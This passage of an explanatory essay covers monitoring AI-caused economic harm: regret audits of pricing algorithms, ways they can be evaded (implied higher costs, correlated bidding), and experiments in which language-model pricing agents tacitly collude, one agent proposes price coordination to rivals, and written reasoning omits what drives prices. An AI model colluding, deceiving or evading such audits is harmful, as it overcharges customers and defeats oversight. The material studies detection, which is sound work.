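A monitor can also detect a rise in margins much sooner if it knows which markets to check. Suppose the 1,000 markets are independent again, but 100 of them use a new pricing program and margins rise only in those 100. A monitor with a list of the 100 markets can detect the rise in about 18 days. One that averages all 1,000 dilutes the rise tenfold and takes about 184 days. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) and *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) develop better methods than averaging for cases where an unknown subset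 of the series changes. A list of the program's customers would be at least as useful as any of these methods, and the company that sells the program already has one.

A monitor could instead run a separate CUSUM for each market. If each one raises a false alarm every 10,000 days, 1,000 of them together raise one every ten days. The operators can restore the overall rate to one per 10,000 days by raising the thresholds until each market produces only one per 10 million days. The logarithm of each market's false alarm interval then rises from 9.2 to 16.1, so the approximate delay for each market is only 75% longer. The larger drawback is that the monitor no longer combines weak evidence from different markets.

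### When no comparison group is left

All these calculations assume that the monitor has a baseline for how the indicator would have behaved without the AI system. This baseline comes from the unexposed group in an experiment and from the indicator's past values in CUSUM.

If everybody uses the assistant, there is no unexposed group for comparison. Epidemiologists have the same problem with causes of disease that affect a whole population. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) explains that the usual studies of individuals cannot detect a cause to which everyone is equally exposed. They find only what makes some people more susceptible than others. Similarly, if the assistant gave every voter the same slanted answers, a study of who changed their mind might correctly find that most were undecided voters, but it would not show that the assistant was responsible, however many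 voters the researchers surveyed.

The researchers could still compare the present with the past, but a recession or a politician's campaign may also have changed support for the tax, and a larger survey would not separate these causes. The past may also be a poor baseline if the slant began before anyone started collecting the ratings, because the "normal" average would already include it. A monitor that regularly updates its baseline to keep up with ordinary trends can also absorb a slow harm into that baseline.

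Another option is to compare heavy users of the assistant with light users, but people who choose to use it heavily may already think differently from those who don't. Lewis and Rao show how badly such differences can distort the estimate of a small effect. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, it breaks even when it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, that existing difference is 600 times as large as the effect of the advertisement. Lewis and Rao call this degree of targeting very modest, which seems wrong for a gap of 10 percentage points, but even a 1-point gap would be 60 times as large as the effect.

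Even when a comparison group exists, exposed people can contaminate it by influencing its members. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on this kind of influence, using an online get-out-the-vote message during the 2012 US presidential election. The experiment found that the message significantly increased voting, even though such messages usually have smaller effects in high-stakes elections.

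Suppose the slanted assistant shifts its users' support for the tax by 3 points, and the users then shift everyone else's by 2 points through conversation. The groups differ by only 1 point, so the researchers need 14,400 people per group instead of 1,600. Even with that many people, they will underestimate the harm, because average support has moved by 2.5 points if half the population uses the assistant. Similarly, when shops that use a pricing program charge more, their rivals can charge more too, so comparing the two understates what customers lose.

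If people mostly influence others in their own town, researchers can reduce this problem by comparing whole towns, some with the assistant and some without. But people in the same town tend to resemble one another, so the data are again correlated. If researchers survey 1,000 people in each town and the correlation between people in the same town is 0.01, they need about 11 times as many people as they would if responses were independent. Detecting an effect of 3 points then takes 18 towns in each group, which is feasible, but detecting an effect of half a point takes 633. If the assistant influences a national debate that reaches every town, no number of towns is enough.

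### What a more capable monitor would add

This arithmetic is simple. CUSUM requires a few basic operations a day, and a weak model could easily write and run a program for it or calculate how many people a survey needs.

A more capable model could help by predicting people's behaviour from their history, which removes some of the ordinary variation. Lewis and Rao found that accounting for past purchases reduced the variance of sales by up to 40%. If a model could explain half the variance, standard errors would fall by 29%, and the survey for a half-point shift would need 28,800 people per group instead of 57,600. To reduce standard errors tenfold, the model would have to explain 99% of the variance, which Lewis and Rao say may be "nearly impossible".

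Better prediction also does not replace a comparison group. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook to test whether analysts could have found the advertisements' effects without randomisation. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, and one of their two methods used machine learning. Neither method reliably recovered the experimental results. The two methods also disagreed widely. For one type of outcome, the median estimated effect was an 83% increase with one method and a 173% increase with the other.

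A company that releases an assistant can create the missing comparison group by randomly choosing some users to receive the new version later. If it has 100 million users, holding back 57,600 of them would affect fewer than one in 1,700. The company would also have to survey these users' opinions, and conversations between users could still make the effect harder to measure. A weak monitor could analyse the answers, but the company must hold these users back before it gives everyone the new version.

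## Theory: auditing a pricing algorithm from its own sales data

An online shop can create a comparison group by varying its prices at random. If 95 in every 100 customers see $10 and the other five see $9, the shop's records eventually show roughly what it would have earned by charging everyone $9. An auditor can use these records to check whether the shop keeps passing up profitable price cuts, as colluding sellers do. The auditor can do this without a theory of the market and without reading the program that sets the prices.

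Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. Their proposal is probably the best theoretical argument that a simple auditor can check a far more sophisticated seller.

### Measuring regret

Hartline and colleagues assume that a seller is not colluding if it earns about as much as it can, given what its rivals currently charge. A colluding seller keeps its price high even though a small cut would win enough extra customers to raise its profit. *Regret* is the profit it gives up by doing so.

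Suppose a seller pays $2 per unit, charges $10 and sells 50 units a day, earning (10 − 2) × 50 = $400. At $9 it would have sold 80 units and earned (9 − 2) × 80 = $560, so its regret is $160 a day.

To write this as a formula, let c be the unit cost and pₜ the price on day t. Let xₜ(p) be the number of units the seller would have sold that day at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The profit at price p is then

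uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p).

Over T days, the seller's average regret for not having charged some other price q every day is

R(q) = (1/T) Σ [uₜ(q) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where Σ means adding up over all the days. *Best-in-hindsight regret* is the largest value of R(q) for any single price q.

*Calibrated regret*, which other researchers call swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price that the seller charged. A replacement rule σ might be "charge $9 whenever you charged $10, and leave your other prices alone". Calibrated regret is the average gain from the best such rule:

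max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Hartline and colleagues define non-collusion as vanishing calibrated regret, meaning that calibrated regret approaches zero as the number of days grows. Since the 2000s, there have been learning algorithms that achieve this no matter what the other sellers do, so any seller can meet the standard on its own. The seller in the example fails the audit if it charges $10 every day and the market stays the same, because its regret remains at $160.

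### Why the weaker measure is not enough

Best-in-hindsight regret is easier to understand, but a colluding seller can pass a test based on it. Suppose that 100 people visit the shop each day and the possible prices are $4, $9 and $10. Half of the days are busy, with the sales described above. On the other half, customers will pay no more than $4, and the seller knows in advance which days these are. It charges $10 on busy days and $4 on quiet days, when it sells 100 units and makes a $200 profit. Its average profit is $300 a day.

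No single price would have done better. Charging $9 every day would have earned $280 a day on average, and charging $4 or $10 would have earned $200. The seller's best-in-hindsight regret is therefore negative. Its gain from recognising quiet days outweighs the profit it loses by not competing on busy ones. Calibrated regret separates that loss from the gain. Replacing $10 with $9 and leaving $4 alone would have earned $380 on average, so the calibrated regret is $80 a day.

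*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that the weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can fail even when no seller has private information. Many common learning algorithms almost always choose a price that would have earned close to the most if charged in every past round. In the paper's example market, a rival can manipulate any such algorithm so that both sellers charge prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of the time. Both then earn more than they could in competition, but their regret still approaches zero.

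The same thing cannot happen if every seller has vanishing calibrated regret. The sellers' prices then approach a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another. In the standard models of two competing sellers that this research uses, prices in such an equilibrium are competitive.

### How much data the audit needs

Nobody observes how many units a seller would have sold at $9 to customers who saw $10. The 2024 version of the audit therefore requires the pricing algorithm to choose every possible price with at least a small probability. The seller logs these probabilities, the price it charged and the resulting sales.

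The auditor then gives more weight to sales at rare prices. If the algorithm had a 5% chance of choosing $9 and a customer who saw $9 bought a unit, the auditor counts this as 1/0.05 = 20 sales at $9. The auditor counts zero sales at $9 for every customer who saw a different price. Over many customers, the overcounts and the zeros average out to the correct rate of sales per customer at $9.

Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

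T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest price, π is the lowest probability the algorithm assigns to any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. With this much data, a seller whose regret per round is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret per round is at least 2r even under the most favourable plausible assumption about its costs fails with probability at least 1 − α.

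In the first example, each of the shop's 100 daily customers is one round, so a regret of $160 a day is $1.60 per customer, and r should be $0.80. Suppose the algorithm can charge only $9 or $10, and picks between them at random for 10% of customers, so that each price has at least a 5% chance. With α at 5%, the formula gives about 2.8 million customers, which would take the shop 77 years but a website with 100,000 customers a day only four weeks. With ten possible prices and still 10% of customers randomised, the number rises to 2.6 billion, which would take even the website about 72 years.

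A simple experiment would be much faster. If demand is stable, Lehr's rule suggests that showing each price to about 75 randomly chosen customers would usually reveal the difference in profit. The formula gives a much larger number partly because it must hold even if demand changes arbitrarily from one customer to the next. The larger number still matters in practice because the test adds a safety margin to the estimated regret and fails any seller with too little data. With two prices, even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need about 700,000 customers to pass. Hartline and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and consider it more suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions.

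By comparison, the auditor needs little intelligence. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement, then adds up the gains. As with CUSUM, a weak monitor could do this with a short program. Other ways of checking an algorithm seem less reliable. A neural network's source code reveals little about its behaviour, and a seller can design a program that behaves well only in tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. The audit avoids this problem by using the prices real customers saw.

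However, the audit depends on an accurate log. Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers could use cryptography to prove that they drew each price from the stated probabilities. An auditor who does not trust the seller's AI model would also want sales figures from a source the model cannot alter, such as a payment company.

### What the 2025 refinement relaxes

Sellers may have good reasons never to charge certain prices. A shop might always charge $2.99 instead of $3.00, or avoid the number 13. Under the 2024 version, such a shop cannot pass without changing its algorithm, even if it competes fiercely.

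The 2025 refinement drops this requirement and tests *pessimistic calibrated regret*, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data. The test assumes that raising the price never increases sales. If the seller in the example had tried $8 and $10 but never $9, and would have sold 85 units at $8, the auditor would assume that it could also have sold 85 at $9. The assumed profit at $9 would be $595 instead of the true $560, so the regret from not charging $9 would be $195 instead of $160. If the seller has never tried a lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

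Gaps in a seller's record therefore count against it. Hartline and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can reliably estimate the true regret for every such record, so some honest sellers will be unable to show that they compete. But their method is at least as lenient as any other that reliably fails sellers whose regret does not vanish. They also show that if the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, an auditor who lacks the logged probabilities can sometimes estimate them from how often each price appears.

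Sellers with poor software can fail either version without colluding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the standard flags algorithms that make statistical mistakes as well as those that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and companies have little reason to use bad ones. A regulator who wanted to punish collusion would need further evidence to distinguish it from statistical mistakes.

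### Sellers that appear to have higher costs

The audit's main weakness is that the auditor rarely knows what a unit costs the seller. Hartline and colleagues let the auditor choose a range of plausible costs and use the one that minimizes the seller's regret. A seller can therefore pass by behaving as though its costs were higher than they are.

If the seller in the example states a cost of c, its profit is 50 × (10 − c) at $10 and 80 × (9 − c) at $9. Profit at $9 minus profit at $10 is 220 − 30c, which falls to zero at a cost of about $7.33.

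| Stated unit cost | Profit at $10 | Profit at $9 | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (the true cost) | $400 | $560 | $160 |
| $5 | $250 | $320 | $70 |
| $7 | $150 | $160 | $10 |
| $7.50 | $125 | $120 | $0 |

At any cost above $7.33, charging $10 looks like the better choice and the seller passes. An honest seller with a true cost of $7.50 would leave the same record. Even a more capable monitor could not tell the two apart from prices and sales alone, but invoices from the seller's suppliers might show the difference.

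This can happen even if nobody lies. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, each of which gave its true cost to a simple learning algorithm. The algorithms usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. At a threshold of 0.006, that seller would have failed the audit if the auditor had known its true cost, but passed if the auditor had considered a cost of 0.30 plausible.

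Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the market. Platforms that ask sellers to enter their costs into a pricing program could also log them. Even partial knowledge would help. If the auditor in the example could establish that the unit cost is at most $5, it would know that the seller's regret is at least $70 a day.

### High prices without threats

Economists have usually thought that collusion requires a system of rewards and punishments. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to start a price war if it doesn't. This view suggests a different kind of audit, one that looks for threats in the pricing algorithm.

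*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an audit can miss prices above the competitive level. The paper analyses two sellers with no costs, where the customer buys from the cheaper one. Even if the customer will pay up to $10, competition would push the price close to zero.

Now suppose one seller, the "optimizer", draws its price at random between $0 and $10 and ignores its rival. The other seller, the "learner", uses an algorithm with vanishing regret. If the learner charges p, it wins whenever the optimizer's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p/10. Its average profit is p × (1 − p/10), which is highest at p = $5, so the learner settles there and earns $2.50 per customer. The optimizer wins the other half of the time, at an average price of $2.50, and earns $1.25 per customer, so customers pay $3.75 on average.

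The optimizer can do better with a more carefully chosen distribution of prices. In numerical calculations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the average price then reached about 74% of what a monopolist would charge, and the two sellers earned roughly equal profits. They also prove that if the learner has vanishing calibrated regret, the two strategies can form an equilibrium, in which neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another algorithm. The optimizer cannot threaten anyone because it does not react to anything, and the learner only adapts to the market.

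Because the learner adapts, it would eventually cut its own price if the optimizer began charging less. Every competitive seller does the same, so an audit that treated this response as a threat would have to fail them all.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes an audit that looks for rewards and punishments. The auditor queries a frozen copy of each firm's pricing policy and maps which prices follow which. In tests on simulated learning algorithms, some features of these maps correlated strongly with a standard profit-based measure of collusion. Finding a punishment scheme could be good evidence against a seller, but finding none would not clear the seller, because a program that draws prices from a fixed distribution can keep them high without punishing anyone.

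The optimizer fails the regret audit. If it had charged $4.99 every time, it would have undercut the learner's $5 and earned $4.99 per customer instead of $1.25, so its regret is $3.74 per customer. The learner has almost no regret and passes, so a regulator who audited only the learner would find nothing wrong, even though customers pay far too much.

The optimizer could not have kept earning $4.99, though, because the learner would soon have lowered its price. The definition of regret deliberately excludes such reactions. Hartline and colleagues quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Their audit effectively requires firms to do this, and it may fail a seller that has made no mistake from its own point of view. That drawback seems reasonable to accept for a rule that an auditor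 can check, but accepting it is a choice about what the law should demand.

Some lawmakers have instead tried to restrict pricing algorithms or the information that passes between them. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a complete ban on implicit information exchange would be too broad. They construct games in which learning with vanishing calibrated regret unavoidably generates information that is valuable to the learner, so a ban would also exclude algorithms that compete. They concede that these games may not be typical of real markets. They favour statistical tests on sales data, with legal protection for algorithms that pass.

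### When one seller's record contains no evidence

All of these audits can fail if the harm comes only from how sellers' behaviour is related. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses auctions in which several companies use bidding agents built on the same AI model. Suppose two agents each bid a random amount between $0 and $1. Each agent's own bids look the same whether the two bid independently or always match. But the higher bid averages about $0.67 when they bid independently and only $0.50 when they match, so the item's seller loses a quarter of the revenue.

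Xu and colleagues prove that if conspiring bidders share a random element that is new in each round, a test that uses only one bidder's history raises an alarm exactly as often for them as for honest bidders, so more data would not help. They argue that regret audits would often miss the conspiracy too. Honest bids usually vary in unexplained ways, which gives honest bidders some regret. In simulations, bidding alike did not add to that regret, but they have not proved that this holds in general.

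A monitor that compares the two agents' bids can detect that the bids move together. It may not be able to tell why, because the same pattern appears when one company lawfully bids under several names.

### Which other harms have a benchmark

The regret audit works because economists can describe harmless pricing precisely. Profit is also easy to measure, and random price changes provide the counterfactual.

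A few other downstream harms come close to this. Suppose a shopping assistant gradually steers millions of people towards shops that pay it a commission. A monitor could compare what each customer paid with the cheapest offer for the same product at that moment, including delivery. The average difference would be the customers' regret. This benchmark is less clear when products differ in quality, but it would reveal an assistant that routinely chose the more expensive of two identical products.

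Financial panics are harder to audit because the harm can arise even when everyone acts in their own best interest. If most customers of a bank are withdrawing their money, each remaining customer is better off withdrawing too. Customers who followed an assistant's advice to withdraw early have no regret, while those who waited may have lost their savings. A regret audit would therefore give the assistant an excellent score even though it started the run. The benchmark for a panic has to cover the whole system, for example by limiting how many customers may receive the same advice on the same day, and somebody has to set that limit.

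Persuasion lacks a benchmark for a different reason. A company could randomly vary its assistant's answers about a tax proposal and measure how each version changes people's support. With enough users, this would supply the counterfactual, but it would not show which version is harmless. If the auditor measures regret by the number of people persuaded, the most manipulative assistant will have the least regret. The auditor could instead measure it by how well people's opinions serve their own interests and values, but then somebody has to know what those opinions should be. Christiano's question of whether Bob should vote for Alice raises the same difficulty.

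Auditors could use partial standards, such as factual accuracy or whether the assistant treats similar claims from opposing parties alike. But equal treatment is a poor standard when the evidence clearly favours one side, and an assistant can pass an accuracy test while always omitting the same argument. An auditor could measure a 3-point shift in support for the tax perfectly and still not know whether the assistant had misled or informed people.

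## Experiments with AI agents that set prices and trade

Theory shows that pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement, but it doesn't show whether AI models do so when a business gives them ordinary instructions. Economists have tested this in simulated markets. They write the formula for how much customers buy, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly, which nobody can do in a real market.

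### A pricing game for language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed an experiment that several later studies copy or extend. They added further tests in a version from August 2026. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make, and a language model sets the price for each seller. In each of 300 periods, both sellers choose a price at the same time. The first seller then sells

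q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing. A seller that undercuts its rival wins many of the rival's customers, but not all of them.

At the competitive price of $1.47, neither seller can raise its current profit by changing its own price alone, and each earns 22.29 per period. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92 and earn 33.75 from each.

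If both sellers charge $1.92, either one can gain by cutting its price. A cut to $1.66 would raise its profit to about 41 for that period and reduce its rival's to about 20. But if the rival responds and both prices fall to $1.47 for good, the seller loses more than 11 in every later period. Let D be its profit from the price cut, C its profit while both prices are high and N its profit at the competitive price. If the seller values profit in the next period at δ times profit now, keeping the price high pays when

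δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N) = (41 − 33.75) / (41 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39.

A seller therefore needs only moderate patience, provided it expects a price cut to start a price war.

The language models do not receive the demand formula. Before each decision, a model receives the production cost, an upper limit on what any customer would pay, and up to 100 periods of data on both models' prices and its own sales and profit. It also receives the notes it wrote to itself in the previous period. It then explains its reasoning, updates the notes and chooses a price. The two models cannot send each other messages, and nobody tells them that the rival is a computer. Their instructions are to maximise the user's long-run profit. The instructions do not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

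Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 for the main experiment because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no rival.

### Two wordings of the same goal

The experiment compared two versions of the instructions. The "profit wording" told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The "sales wording" encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each wording and measured prices over the last 50 periods. In some runs they multiplied all costs and prices by 3.2 or 10 to vary the currency unit. The figures here are divided by the same number to reverse this.

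Prices ended up above the competitive level with both wordings. With the sales wording, the average price was $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The profit wording led to substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

The sales wording did not give the model any new information. When Fish and colleagues asked models given each wording whether undercutting a rival typically increases sales, the models answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording probably changed which considerations the model emphasised. A merchant could easily choose the more harmful wording without intending any harm, and a monitor that checked the instructions for signs of collusion would find none.

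The result also held when demand varied randomly, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers used different wordings. Telling the models to prefer earlier profit to later profit left the average price almost unchanged, at $1.685 instead of $1.689. The instruction did not specify how strong this preference should be, so even a perfectly rational seller might have stayed patient enough to keep its price high.

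In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. GPT-5.2 still set prices above the competitive level. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72, about 70% and 55% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Average profit was 27.19, about 43% of the way from competitive profit to monopoly profit. They used only the profit wording, so the test does not show whether GPT-5.2 is less sensitive to wording than GPT-4.

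### What a monitor would see

Fish and colleagues print one full prompt given to a seller about to set its tenth price. In the previous four periods, this seller had charged $2.15, $1.95, $1.85 and $1.80, while its rival had charged $2.00, $1.90, $1.85 and $1.80. In its notes, the seller planned to keep its price slightly below the rival's. The latest price of $1.80 was still 22% above the competitive price, but a monitor would see falling prices and a plan to undercut, which are both signs of competition.

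The prompt does not contain the competitive price, but a monitor could estimate it by fitting a demand formula to the nine periods of prices and sales. It would then find that the seller earned 32.66 by matching its rival's $1.80 but could have earned about 36 by charging $1.61. A regret audit measures this kind of gap. In this simple market, a short program could find the gap from the history, but the monitor would still have to choose the right kind of formula and assume that the two products are equally good.

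Reading the seller's reasoning would probably help less. For the 25,200 pricing decisions in the main experiment, the models wrote plans containing 88,419 sentences. Only 239 of these sentences mention a price war, so fewer than 1% of the plans can mention one. Of the 239, 221 are closer to a plan to avoid a price war than to a plan to start one. A typical example is "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".

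Any shopkeeper might write about wanting to avoid a price war, since businesses have good reasons to avoid them and one seller's decision not to cut its price is usually harmless and legal. A monitor that flagged such statements would wrongly flag many honest sellers and still miss most of the decisions that kept prices high. The harm comes from the level that both prices reach, which the models rarely discuss as a problem.

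Asking the model directly does not help detect collusion either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no and described price coordination as illegal and unethical.

Collusion is much easier to detect when the sellers can talk to each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". This is action-level harm, because a weak monitor could recognise the proposal from the message alone. Banning such messages would not have affected Fish and colleagues' sellers, which never sent any.

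### Implanting a worry about price wars

A model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what determines its decision. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's stated concern about price wars affected the prices it set. They returned to an early point in a finished run, replaced the seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and deleted its other notes. Then they asked the model for a new price and compared it with the original.

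Fish and colleagues did this 3,024 times, using three different sentences. Prices rose by 3.9 cents on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Deleting the notes might have affected prices too, but it cannot explain the whole result, because prices fell by 3.8 cents when they used the same procedure to implant sentences about undercutting.

The price-war sentences had a larger effect with the sales wording (5.8 cents) than with the profit wording (2.0 cents). Fish and colleagues suggest that the profit wording already made the models inclined to avoid price wars, even when their written reasoning did not mention them. If so, the written reasoning leaves out some of what influences the price.

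The experiment shows that such worries can raise the next price, but they seem to explain only part of the markup. Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment between sellers. With the profit wording, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the seller's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next period. With the sales wording, it was only 0.2 cents lower. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. However, the demand formula implies that a seller interested only in its current profit would cut its price by about 4 cents. The observed responses therefore do not distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

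A company could use the same method to investigate its own pricing model by rerunning a decision with different notes. This would show what the model would have decided, but not how rivals and customers would have reacted over the following months.

### When high prices break down

Fish and colleagues mostly gave both sellers the same model and the same information, but real competitors differ more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much these differences matter, using the open model DeepSeek-R1 in a similar game. They told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and impatient sellers to maximise it over a short one.

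| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient model and one simpler program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

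The first three rows fit the theory. An impatient seller gives more weight to the immediate gain from a price cut than to the later losses from a price war, and a seller that cannot see its rivals' past prices cannot reliably punish them for cutting prices. A difference in size between the models hardly lowered prices. The larger model set a high price, and the smaller one followed it.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, which seems right for markets with five sellers, but in several other cases customers paid 7–11% too much. Differences between sellers can reduce overcharges, but smaller overcharges are harder to detect. By Lehr's rule, a monitor needs about ten times as much data to detect a 7% increase as a 22% increase, if the ordinary variation stays the same.

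How a company connects a model to its market may matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller, which should push prices almost down to cost. Models that saw the full history of prices, including their rival's, and chose a new price every period could still keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models saw only summaries of their own profits and periodically chose a range of prices with a probability for each. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which differences lowered prices.

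When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, in some markets one model set a very high price and its rival learned to charge just below it. The first model sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. The sellers regularly undercut each other, but both prices stayed above cost. A monitor that treated undercutting as proof of competition would wrongly clear them. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than the model and its instructions. For a monitor, this means the record should also include what information the model receives and how often it can change its price.

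### Punishment or a failure to learn

Before language models, researchers mostly studied *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two such programs could learn to keep prices high and punish price cuts. But learning took about a million periods, or more than a century if prices change every hour.

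*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer method called soft actor-critic. It replaces the table with neural networks, so one result also changes the program's estimates for similar prices. In the same kind of market that Fish and colleagues used, learning took about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices. That is much faster than learning with a table, but still slow compared with a language model that reaches high prices within 300 periods.

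Frick then tested whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts. He stopped their learning and forced one seller to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. In 36% of these tests, the seller earned no more over 100 periods than it would have without the cut. In those cases, the rival typically lowered its own price in response, and both sellers then gradually returned to high prices.

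Frick's abstract gives the 36% figure as a share of simulations, but his detailed results count tests of individual sellers. The share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and a seller had little to gain from cutting its price. So the figure alone does not show that the programs learned to punish price cuts. The price movements after a cut are better evidence, though Frick mainly shows them for cases where the cut was unprofitable.

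In the other 64% of tests, cutting the price would have been profitable, but the typical gain was a few hundredths of a per cent or less, partly because Frick averages the effect of a one-period cut over 100 periods. Such programs may keep prices high because they have not learned to exploit each other, rather than because the threat of punishment deters them.

On average, profits reached about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. According to Frick's benchmark, sellers that chose prices at random would have reached about 40%, so high profits alone don't prove that sellers have learned a collusive strategy. Customers pay too much in either case, and a monitor that tracks profit margins could detect both. To distinguish collusion from random pricing, someone would have to force one seller to cut its price, as Frick did, and watch how its rival reacted.

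### Traders that hold back

In financial markets, traders can collude by trading cautiously. Suppose a share costs $100 and several traders know it is worth $110. If one of them buys a large amount, the price quickly rises towards $110 and the chance to profit disappears. If they all buy slowly, they can share a larger profit, at the expense of the people who sell to them too cheaply.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators run by Q-learning programs. Without communicating, the programs earned more than they would have in competition. This happened in two ways. One was the threat of punishment. Each program traded cautiously because aggressive trading would lead its rivals to trade aggressively too. The other was a shared learning error. A program that trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck may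 abandon the strategy, even if it is profitable on average. If all the programs learn in the same way, they can all become too cautious.

A monitor that looked for retaliation would miss both the shared learning error and pricing programs that keep prices high without threats. To detect the error, it would need an estimate of how much the traders would have bought if they had competed.

Similar learning errors can also hurt the investors themselves. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. The investors that used Q-learning all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were strong. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad early experience stops a learner from trying an option again. Investors that used language models never withdrew when the investments were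 strong, but their decisions were unpredictable in intermediate cases. A monitor would therefore need to know what kind of program the investors used before it could anticipate a run on the fund.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) described newer research in which AI speculators with better information could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, speculators might buy a share until its price rises from $100 to $105, wait for these investors to push it to $112, and then sell to them.

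The first purchases in this example would look the same as those of an honest trader who thought the share was underpriced. A monitor with both groups' orders could later see who bought early and who sold at the peak price. But an honest trader who bought early and took a profit would leave a similar record, so the monitor would also need evidence of planning or of a pattern repeated across many shares.

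### Attempts to bring prices down

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies in Fish and colleagues' game. To save money, Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1, which colluded less than GPT-4. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the sales wording, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. Wording therefore mattered with this model too, but prices were not high with both wordings, as they had been in Fish and colleagues' study.

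Garra then ran the game seven times for each combination of wording and remedy. In the comparison runs without a remedy, the profit wording led to an average price of $1.73, which is 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

The first remedy, a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market, reduced the 57% to 24%, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The second was a financial penalty. The simulated regulator added up each seller's past overcharges, multiplied the total by a probability of detection that rose with market prices, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The penalty brought the average price to within 8% of the competitive level on the same scale, even though the models had no access to the penalty formula, only to the lower profits that high prices now earned.

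The third remedy was a new seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive price. It had the largest effect, and prices in all 14 runs ended below the competitive price for a market with three sellers. But the new seller took customers from the other two, so the result partly reflects ordinary competition. A regulator also cannot easily add a competitor to every market.

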